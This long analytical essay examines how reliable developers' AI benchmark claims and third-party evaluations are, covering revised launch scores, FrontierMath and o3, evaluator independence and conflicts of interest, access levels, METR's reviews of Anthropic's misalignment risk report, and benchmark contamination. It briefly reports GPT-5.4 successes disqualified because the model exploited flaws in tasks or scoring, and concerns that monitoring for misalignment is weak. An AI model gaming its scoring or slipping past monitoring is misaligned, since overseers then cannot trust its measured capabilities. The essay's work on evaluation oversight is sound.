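A motive to exaggerate doesn't prove that developers' scores are biased. On GPQA-Diamond, developers' published scores closely matched Epoch AI's. But that test is public and easy to repeat, so outsiders would soon notice an exaggerated score. Developers have more freedom to exaggerate when nobody else can easily run the test.

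### The changing scores of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon with different figures. Forlini traced the changes through archived copies of the page:

| Score | First version | Around 5:20 p.m. | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
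| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%. Its first lead over Fable 5.1, apparently four problems out of 41, was too small to be statistically significant. If each model had one attempt per problem, the eight-problem lead in the second version was significant regardless of how much their answers overlapped, but whether the six-problem lead in the third was significant depended on the overlap.

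OpenAI told Fortune that most scores vary by a few points with the version, scaffold and run, and that its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of what customers could get. It also said that Sol's 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and that it might go back to 5.5%. Some of the changes raised the scores of two models from Anthropic, a competitor, by 1.5 and 1.9 points on HealthBench Professional, a medical test.

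This is weak evidence of manipulation, but better evidence that a developer can have several defensible numbers to choose from and that readers may not learn how it chose. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that Astra's system card, the technical report on the model, didn't even give the number of items in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, considers late changes normal but would like companies to report what changed about the test.

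An outside test of Astra on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 showed how much its score depended on the harness, which the headline score did not show. OpenAI's page listed a score of 99.99%. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with its standard one.

### FrontierMath and o3

Readers can check many of the scores reported for closed models, because anyone can pay to query a released model. The exceptions are scores that depend on an unreleased version, a private scaffold or more compute than customers can buy. The best-known example is OpenAI's score for o3 on FrontierMath.

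Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of original and extremely hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but a planned holdout of 50. The holdout would let Epoch AI test models on problems whose solutions no developer had seen. Epoch AI may publish results for any model, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems.

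Many of the contributing mathematicians did not know these details. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November launch but did not get permission until just before the o3 announcement in December. Even then, Epoch AI did not explain who owned the problems or had access to them. It has since acknowledged that it should have been more open.

At the December announcement, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that existing products solved less than 2% of FrontierMath and that o3 solved over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on April 18 Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3*. OpenAI's published results had also included a lower score for o3, which matches Epoch AI's result, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores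 lower*.

### Four possible explanations for the gap

Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's runs. Its notes on the benchmark, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, suggest that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more compute or different problems. The model had also changed.

The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290, and the 180 may have been easier. But 10% of 290 is only 29 problems. If all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, the released o3 would have scored 16% on them. FrontierMath also had ten public problems that Epoch AI left out of its test. Adding all ten gives 39 of 180, or 22%, which is still short of 25%. (This assumes that OpenAI's 180 problems were all among the 300 in the later set.)

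ARC Prize, which tested both versions of o3, reports in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) that OpenAI confirmed the released model was different from the December preview. The released model could process images, and OpenAI had adjusted it for chat and other products. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles, the preview scored 76% with low compute and 88% with high, while the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. Part of the preview's lead may have come from its training, which included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. OpenAI did not train the released model on the dataset directly.

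OpenAI also told ARC Prize that the released product did not offer the amount of computing available to the preview. Because the version and the computing changed together, neither benchmark shows how much each contributed. To separate their effects, someone would have to run the preview within the product's computing limits, but outsiders had no access to the preview after the product's release.

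We know the least about the scaffold. Results for the smaller o3-mini suggest that it could matter a great deal. OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini scored 39% on SWE-bench Verified with an open scaffold and 61% with an internal one. OpenAI also reported a provisional score of over 32% on FrontierMath for o3-mini at high effort when prompted to use a Python tool. Epoch AI measured 11%, according to its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer. Epoch AI's published set-up also lets models run Python, so access to the tool probably doesn't explain the difference. Glazer had the model's reasoning from the high-scoring run. It was extremely long, and the model caught its own mistakes fairly well, which suggests that more computing explains at least part of the difference.

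OpenAI also had most of the solutions, so some people wondered whether it had trained on them. Having the solutions is not evidence of that, and the known differences in version and computing could plausibly explain the gap. Epoch AI's result was useful because it showed that someone who bought o3 in April should not have expected a score of 25%, which OpenAI's headline figure did not make clear. The result doesn't show that the 25% was false.

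### How often scores from different organisations can be compared

Few results get a second measurement. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results, covering 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. For 98.2% of these pairs, only one party had reported a score.

The lone reporter in that 98.2% of cases seems usually to have been a leaderboard or another outside organisation rather than the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Scaffolds and budgets also affect scores most on agent benchmarks, so a second measurement would be especially valuable there.

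The paper gives two very different figures for how often reporters disagree. Of the 181 groups with matching measures from several organisations, 94 (51.9%) differed by more than the 5% threshold, but only 7.2% of the pairs with more than one reporter did.

These percentages have different denominators. The 7.2% is a share of all the roughly 900 pairs with several reporters. In many of those pairs, the reporters probably used different measures, such as single-attempt accuracy and a majority vote. Those pairs would have no matching scores to compare, so they would not count as disagreements. The 51.9% is the better guide to what happens when two organisations publish comparable figures, but it covers a small and probably untypical set of results, because organisations are more likely to retest popular models.

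The 5% threshold also doesn't account for sampling error. Suppose Model A has an even chance on 10 of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition and always gets the same results on the other 20. Two careful evaluators who each run the test once will get scores more than 5 points apart about half the time. On a test as long as MMLU, a 2-point difference would be far too large to be due to chance, but it would fall under the threshold. The 51.9% therefore includes some differences due to chance and leaves out some real ones. It also counts differences in either direction, so it can't show whether developers exaggerate.

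### Mistakes by outsiders

When an outside score is lower than the developer's, the outside evaluator may be wrong. The developer knows which settings suit its model and has had months to try them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) supports this point with a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which models carried out long cyberattacks on simulated networks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated the danger.

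OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher capability scores, but Epoch AI's own records support the point that outside tests can understate a model's capability. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its FrontierMath token budget tenfold because models increasingly ran into the old limit. Its July 2025 test of Grok 4 on the 48 hardest problems had a more serious flaw. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%, but eight of its attempts hit connection errors, which Epoch AI generally marked as wrong. If Grok 4 had been able to finish those eight and had solved them all, it would have scored 19%.

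Outside evaluators can also write faulty tests. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That is a lot of errors for a test that mathematicians had checked, and it makes both of the earlier o3 scores less exact than they looked. Epoch AI published the counts and date of the correction, so readers at least know to distrust scores from the old version.

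Some mistakes make a model look better than it is. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and disqualified successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring.

Under-elicitation mainly weakens findings that a model can't do something. An outsider who finds that a model can't help plan a cyberattack might get the opposite result with a better scaffold, but if the outsider finds that it can, the developer can't reply that the outsider used it badly. Outside tests are therefore better at refuting a claim that a model is harmless than a claim that it is capable.

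Outside evaluations also take money and time. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that comprehensive replication takes substantial time and computing. Launch schedules make the work harder, since an outsider who tests a model two weeks before launch may not be testing the version that customers get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for regular outside audits, notes that companies also frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access for a new risk assessment.

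### Whether anyone acts on the findings

Even an accurate outside test changes little if nobody responds to it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

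Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

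A company that quietly fixed a fault, or announced a fix without saying what prompted it, would still be among the 154, so the 86% is not the share of findings that companies ignored. But readers can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, so they can't assume that a critical evaluation led to any change. The study proposes formal rules for response, repair and follow-up, modelled on those for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

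The last of the five premises has the weakest support, at least for safety findings. Capability scores are different because buyers and journalists can use them without the developer's cooperation. The trade press reported Epoch AI's o3 result within days.

### Replication, review and joint testing

The Frontier Model Forum describes three roles for outside assessors. In confirmation, they check the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or examining whether its evidence supports its conclusions. In robustness assessments, they choose their own methods, which may include trying to break through the model's safeguards. In supplementation, they lend the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, for example in classified subjects. Supplementation can improve a test, but it does less to settle doubts about the developer's account, because the assessors are there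 to help produce the evidence rather than check it.

For someone deciding how far to trust a claim, it matters more who runs the model and who sees the records.

Outsiders can replicate an evaluation using only public access if the model is on sale and the benchmark is available. Replication can catch coding mistakes and unusual sensitivity to the prompt. But if the scores disagree, replication alone may not show why, as happened with o3.

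An outsider reviewing the developer's evidence reads documents and test records without necessarily running the model. This can reveal that a test of biological knowledge is weak evidence of the ability to make a weapon, or that a conclusion goes further than the data. The Forum acknowledges that reviewing methods on paper cannot catch faults that appear only when the tests run. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits of its kind.

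In joint testing, the developer and the outsider divide the work. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath 16 times and Epoch AI graded the answers. This can verify a score from a system that outsiders can't run themselves. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR marks several of its evaluations as partnerships, including one of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and marks its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. OpenAI gives some evaluators records of its models' reasoning and guidance on getting the best performance from the models. That reduces the risk of under-elicitation but makes the outsider more dependent on the developer.

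For Model A, the choice would depend on the claim:

| Claim | Outside replication | Review of the developer's evidence | Joint testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It answered 170 of 198 questions correctly on June 2–3 | Shows only whether a new run gives a similar score | Can verify it, if the records are complete | Can verify it, if the outsider graded that run |
| Customers can expect about 86% on this test | Can verify it directly | Can check whether the tested version matches the product | Can verify it, if both use the released version |
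| An unreleased version scores 86% | Impossible without access | Can check the records and calculations | Can verify it |
| It cannot help with a dangerous task | Limited by the outsider's skill and budget | Can find dangers that the tests missed | Combines the developer's knowledge with the outsider's methods, but cannot prove a negative |

Checking a claim about safeguards inside the company would require more access than outside evaluators normally get. Most outside evaluations of the most advanced models have not covered developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

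For a released model and a public benchmark, replication is usually the best place to start, because it takes relatively few resources and the developer can't veto it. Joint testing takes more resources, but they are justified when the claim is that a model is too weak to be dangerous, because the developer has the least reason to try hard to get a high score on such a test, and an outsider working alone may not know how.

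## What makes an outside evaluator independent

Suppose Model A's developer claims that the model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, and hires an outside laboratory to check. The laboratory owns no shares in the developer, but the developer chooses the tests, allows five days for them, can cut passages from the report, and will decide next year whether to hire the laboratory again. Although this is a third-party evaluation, the developer can influence the result in several ways.

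Independence therefore has several parts, and an evaluator can have some of them without the others:

| Part | How it could distort the result | What the report should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The evaluator may avoid findings that would cost it income | All payments, including free use of models, and the evaluator's other main funders |
| Who owns and governs the evaluator | Owners, board members or staff may gain from a particular finding | Their ties to the developer, its investors and its rivals |
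| Who chooses the questions | The developer can steer the tests away from weak points | Who proposed each test, and which tests the developer refused |
| Access | The evaluator can't find a problem in something it never saw | Which versions, records and staff it had access to, and what it asked for and didn't get |
| Time | A rushed test may miss an ability or a fault | Start and end dates, and the work left undone |
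| Who may edit or block publication | Unwelcome findings may disappear | The developer's rights, whether it used them, and whether the missing material mattered |
| Future access | The evaluator may soften its findings so that the developer invites it back | When the arrangement ends, and who can end it early |

Developers could include much of this in the system card they already publish with a model. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 25 earlier works about AI evaluation, proposes reporting the auditor's identity and access, the audit's scope and methods, the integrity of the process and any review of the work.

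The number of evaluators also matters if the developer can block publication. Suppose an evaluator clears 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones. A clean report is then three times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. Now suppose the developer hires three such evaluators, who work independently, and publishes one clean report if it gets any. At least one of the three will clear a dangerous model 65.7% of the time (1 − 0.7³) and a safe model 99.9% of the time. The published report looks the same, but it is now only about one and a half times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. The evaluator may not know about the other two, so the developer has to state how many evaluations it commissioned.

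### AEF-1 and the letter on embedded evaluators

Evaluators have started to write rules for themselves. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems. On December 4, 2025, the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as covering independence, access and transparency, and notes that METR's staff contributed to it. The rules on independence include these:

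- The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator (§2.2).
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest that are relevant to the evaluation (§2.4).
- It must disclose any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it (§2.4(3)).
- It must state whether anyone on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor (§2.4(5)).

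The standard thus rules out control by the developer and handles these other ties through disclosure. Some evaluators have added their own rules. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, conducts every assessment under a set of principles that expand on AEF-1.

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its staff's. The forum responded on September 18 with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets five conditions:

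1. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. No payment may depend on the findings, and the evaluator has full editorial control. It must also disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
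3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact the report only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. The company must not retaliate against reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Protection should include funding that continues after such a conclusion.
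5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The letter goes further than the AEF-1 rules listed above in at least one respect. Its first condition covers ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, including a rival, whereas Section 2.2 of AEF-1 concerns control by the developer under evaluation. The letter's phrase "other significant commercial business" leaves room for a fee for the evaluation itself, provided the fee does not depend on the findings.

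Many of the signatories run evaluation organisations, so they would benefit from greater demand for evaluators. That is no reason to reject the conditions, most of which would make their own work stricter. The signatories also call embedded evaluation a complement to wider outside oversight rather than a replacement for it.

### Past jobs, job offers and rival companies

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced the financial and career ties between the forum's twelve member organisations and AI companies. People involved in the project replied by pointing to AEF-1. Five days after the first essay, Bak-Coleman published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which examined that standard for loopholes.

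The employment question is the clearest of them. It covers only people who "simultaneously" work for the developer, so an evaluator could truthfully answer "no" about someone who left the company last month, just finished consulting for it, or has a job offer from it. Conflict-of-interest rules in science usually cover the previous several years. The journal PNAS, for example, counts interests from the 48 months before submission.

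Bak-Coleman describes three evaluators who had ties to a company whose work they assessed. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. A contributor to an earlier METR report that covered OpenAI had recently left OpenAI, which the report's checklist did not mention. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI later coauthored a Transluce evaluation of GPT-4o, and OpenAI lists that researcher as a contributor to the model's system card.

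The wording of §2.4(5) supports the criticism. However, the general duty in §2.4 is wider and covers job talks, which are plainly a potential conflict of interest. METR included those talks in its own list of disclosures, so readers could find out about them even though the checklist question missed them. The general duty didn't lead to the same disclosure about the former OpenAI employee, at least in the checklist. A question about the past four years and any current job talks would close most of this gap and take an evaluator a few minutes to answer.

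Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't settle whether the person should take part. Barring everyone who has worked in the industry would exclude most of the people who know how a frontier company trains and tests its models, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) puts expertise first among the things an evaluator needs. On the panels that write medical guidelines for two American heart associations, a member with a tie to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator could similarly let a recent employee of the developer help design the tests but not decide the conclusions. It would be safer to exclude anyone negotiating for a job with the developer from the project, because the developer can still reward that person for a favourable result.

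The second loophole is that §2.2 alone would allow OpenAI to control an organisation that evaluates its competitor Anthropic, or the reverse. The nearest real case is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Readers should know about the investment, but it is weak evidence of biased judgement, because the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's stake would also create an unusual incentive, since a rival gains from findings that are too harsh.

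### Donors, free tokens and friends

Many evaluators take no fees from developers and rely on donations. Bak-Coleman argues that this only shifts the conflict of interest, because billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The second essay adds that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

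The text of §2.2 supports this, because its ban on control applies to the developer and not to a donor who owns shares in the developer. The letter has a similar gap, since its first condition covers the companies but not their shareholders. An evaluator could still treat a donor's stake as a potential conflict under §2.4, but the clause's general wording doesn't make this certain.

None of this shows that a donor has changed a finding. Bak-Coleman expects the reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares, and answers that the objection is to the structure and whether the public can trust it. Bak-Coleman applies METR's own conflict-of-interest test, which is whether fully publishing a potential conflict would make "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" trust the assessment materially less. It is fair to ask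 how readers would feel if an oil company's investors funded the organisation that inspects it. Evaluators could at least name any donor who supplies a large share of their budget and ask that donor to declare holdings in AI companies.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues against the independence of one evaluator, METR. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that the charity Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

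The essay is a polemic, and its explanation of the RAND grant's purpose is an acknowledged guess without proof, but its comparison with accountancy is useful. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, as would one whose manager had done so. Free tokens are harder to judge. An evaluator has to use a closed model to test it, so free use for the test is a working condition. Free use for other research is closer to income, and a report should state its approximate value.

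Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with future access. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a critical report has a reason to soften it, even if the company has made no threat. Gyges makes the same point about METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which Anthropic can end. The letter's fourth condition partly addresses this by ruling out retaliation. It mentions lawsuits and funding, but doesn't explicitly promise that a critical evaluator will be let in next time. Disclosure does little here because the pressure exists whether or not readers know about it. A contract for several years would reduce the pressure, as would a rule that someone other than the company decides on renewal.

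### When the company under audit pays

Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, and the collapse of Enron in 2001 showed the danger. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it. The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 still lets companies pay their auditors, but with restrictions. Independent directors, not managers, hire the auditor. The act bars the auditor from selling the company many other services, and the partner in charge must change every five years. If a member of the audit team becomes the company's chief financial officer, the firm generally can't audit the company for the next year.

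AI evaluators could adopt most of this. The rule on other services already has a counterpart in the letter's first condition. That rule might matter for Accenture, a consulting company that Anthropic named in October 2026 as one of its evaluators, and a report by Accenture should disclose any other business it does with Anthropic. The rule about chief financial officers is stricter than AEF-1's employment question, because it penalizes the whole firm when a member of the team takes a top job with the client.

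Paying an evaluator the same fee whatever it finds only partly protects its independence, because the developer can still decline to renew the contract. If the fee is $500,000 a year, this year's payment is safe whatever the report contains, but the developer decides whether the evaluator gets another $2 million over the next four years. That could be most of a small organisation's budget. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small enough to be vulnerable to this kind of dependence.

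Another approach takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Developers could pay into it without choosing who tests them. The body would also need protection from the industry, since a fund that depends on voluntary contributions from five companies could lose a fifth of its income if one withdrew over a bad report.

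### From the public interface to internal records

An evaluator with no financial ties can still reach a wrong conclusion if it sees too little. Access runs from what any customer has to what only trusted employees have:

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send prompts and read the answers | Abilities that the safeguards block, and how the developer trained the model |
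| Extended testing | Use a version without safeguards, read the full reasoning, train the model further | The model's internal calculations |
| Weights and infrastructure | Examine the internal calculations and check which version is running | Whether staff follow the company's safety procedures |
| Internal records and staff | Read logs, incident reports and private assessments, and interview employees | Anything the company failed to record or deliberately conceals |

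Researchers call testing through the interface alone "black-box" and testing with the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, "white-box". The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim. The public interface is enough to check Model A's science score but not the claim about biological weapons, because a refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that prompt but little about what the model knows. To check a claim that the company would notice if its models misbehaved internally, the evaluator needs the company's records more than access to the model.

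Access also includes information and time. An evaluator who has the weights for five days may learn less than one who has ordinary access for three months, particularly if nobody explains which prompts and tools get the best results from the model. Staff size also limits what an evaluator can do. Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but describes it only in broad terms. Draft EU rules on the European Commission's own powers are more specific. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, the draft covers access to model weights and hosting infrastructure, inspection of the system's state, and every level of access a provider gives its employees. The AI Act mentions only interfaces and "further appropriate technical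 means and tools, including source code". The institute supports the change partly because some risks can't be found through an interface.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for regular audits, sorts such differences into four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited audit of particular systems (AAL-1) to continuous checking meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor (AAL-4). According to a summary by the consultancy RockCyber, the paper calls for all frontier AI to meet at least AAL-1 and for the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. The paper describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet achievable, for technical and organisational reasons.

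The levels help readers judge how much an audit could have missed. An AAL-1 audit can find mistakes and unsupported conclusions, but it gives less protection against a company that hides relevant records. The levels rate the audit rather than the company, though the two are easy to confuse. A developer with poor safety practices could undergo a very thorough audit, which would make the unfavorable verdict more credible.

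### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment of that section on October 20.

METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its review "relatively lightweight". METR had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team on October 15, and it did not have that access. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change its conclusions.

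Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It described the risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

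The review was much more useful because it gave the reason for its verdict. On its own, "METR agrees that the risk is low" would have sounded like approval of Anthropic's safety work. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to do great harm, the conclusion may not hold for the next, more capable model.

Anthropic allowed the publication of such a critical review, which is some evidence that its veto did not distort this one. It is weaker evidence about the veto in general. Readers can't know whether METR would have written more sharply without the veto, and the public might never learn that a company had vetoed a different review. The arrangement also fell short of the letter's conditions on editorial control, redaction and access, though METR had accepted the terms earlier and expected different ones in future.

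The next two documents came out on November 5. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and extensive other data for this work, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the same work. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

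| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The private risk report and extensive other internal data |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto or redact the review | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing from the review | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| What METR could disclose about redactions | That there were none | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them |

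In November, METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Greater access gave METR more information, but readers could check a smaller share of it. They had to rely on METR's judgement about ambiguous evidence they couldn't see, and a member of the team on this assessment was in talks about a job with Anthropic. METR's disclosures are better than most and let readers see this problem, but they don't show how somebody else would have interpreted the evidence readers couldn't see. The letter's second condition would help, because a second organisation with different funders could examine the same records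 and report whether it agreed.

METR also included a redaction statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report opens with the assessment window, February 16 to March 16, and a statement that, except where noted, no company's redactions hid information important to the conclusions. Any evaluator could use two similar sentences to cover the time and editing rows in the table of disclosures.

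### Evidence that outsiders can examine

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) responded to the companies' offers of access in September with the warning in its title. An evaluator can spend months inside a company and produce nothing that supports a conclusion, for example if it attends meetings but never tests whether the monitoring catches a planted fault. Announcing that a respected organisation has been given access may reassure the public long before there are any findings. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), published by NPR, reported that outside testing at Anthropic and OpenAI was expanding amid many questions about the science and the field's independence.

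Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science of measuring AI risk is not yet mature enough to justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". A financial auditor checks accounts against settled rules. But AI companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control that someone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that a wider group of researchers can debate it and develop standards.

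Her argument is strongest where experts would disagree about the same data, as METR and Anthropic's researchers could have about the redacted evidence. It is weaker for a simple factual check. One competent outsider with the complete records can settle whether Model A answered 170 of 198 questions correctly, without publishing any of the questions. The public needs to see more of the evidence when a conclusion requires more judgement.

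Anthropic replies, in effect, that some of this information could help malicious actors or competitors, so it gives evaluators deep access and asks them to publish reasoned conclusions. The risk of helping malicious actors is a fair reason to withhold details of a dangerous capability. Protecting a commercial lead is a weaker reason from the public's point of view. The letter's time limit on redactions would work well for commercial secrets, because most of them lose their value within a year or two.

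Deep access also makes evaluators a target. METR (2026) reported two outside attacks during the year. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and ran up a substantial bill in credits. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

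For an organisation of about 35 people, spending on security competes with spending on the evaluations themselves. A developer can legitimately refuse to give its weights or records to an evaluator that can't protect them, but it can also use security as an excuse to refuse a critical evaluator. If only two or three organisations can afford to meet the security requirements, each developer will have few evaluators to choose from, and each evaluator will have more to lose by offending a developer. Publishing the requirements and applying them equally to every applicant would make that excuse harder to use. Outside funding would let more evaluators meet the requirements.

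## Secret test questions and sealed test environments

Even an outside evaluator with no ties to Model A's developer and access to every internal record can publish a misleading score if the test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. This contamination often happens by accident.

### How questions get into training data

Developers train language models on huge collections of text from the web, where many benchmark questions already appear. Benchmark makers take questions from exams and websites, then publish the finished test on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub. People copy the questions again onto forums and exam-preparation sites. Secret questions can also leak if an evaluator sends them to a developer's servers and the developer later trains on them.

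*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of contamination. In exact contamination, the training data contains copies of the test questions. In semantic contamination, it contains reworded versions of them. In domain-level contamination, it contains questions from the same source as the test, as when a developer splits a benchmark at random and trains on one half. This last kind makes the score a worse guide to performance on questions from other sources, though it is hard to call it cheating, since students also practise on old exam papers.

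### How much exposure raises a score

The most direct way to measure the effect is to contaminate a model on purpose. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text plus up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. Up to ten copies barely changed scores, but about 100 copies raised them close to their ceiling. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to about zero, so the models hadn't learned mathematics.

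The largest of these models had only 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without contamination. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, tested two larger models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, on 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task had four options, and the right one depended on a private fact that the task did not reveal. Singh trained two versions of each model for each programming language and gave each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, so for every task, only one of the two versions had been given the fact needed to answer it.

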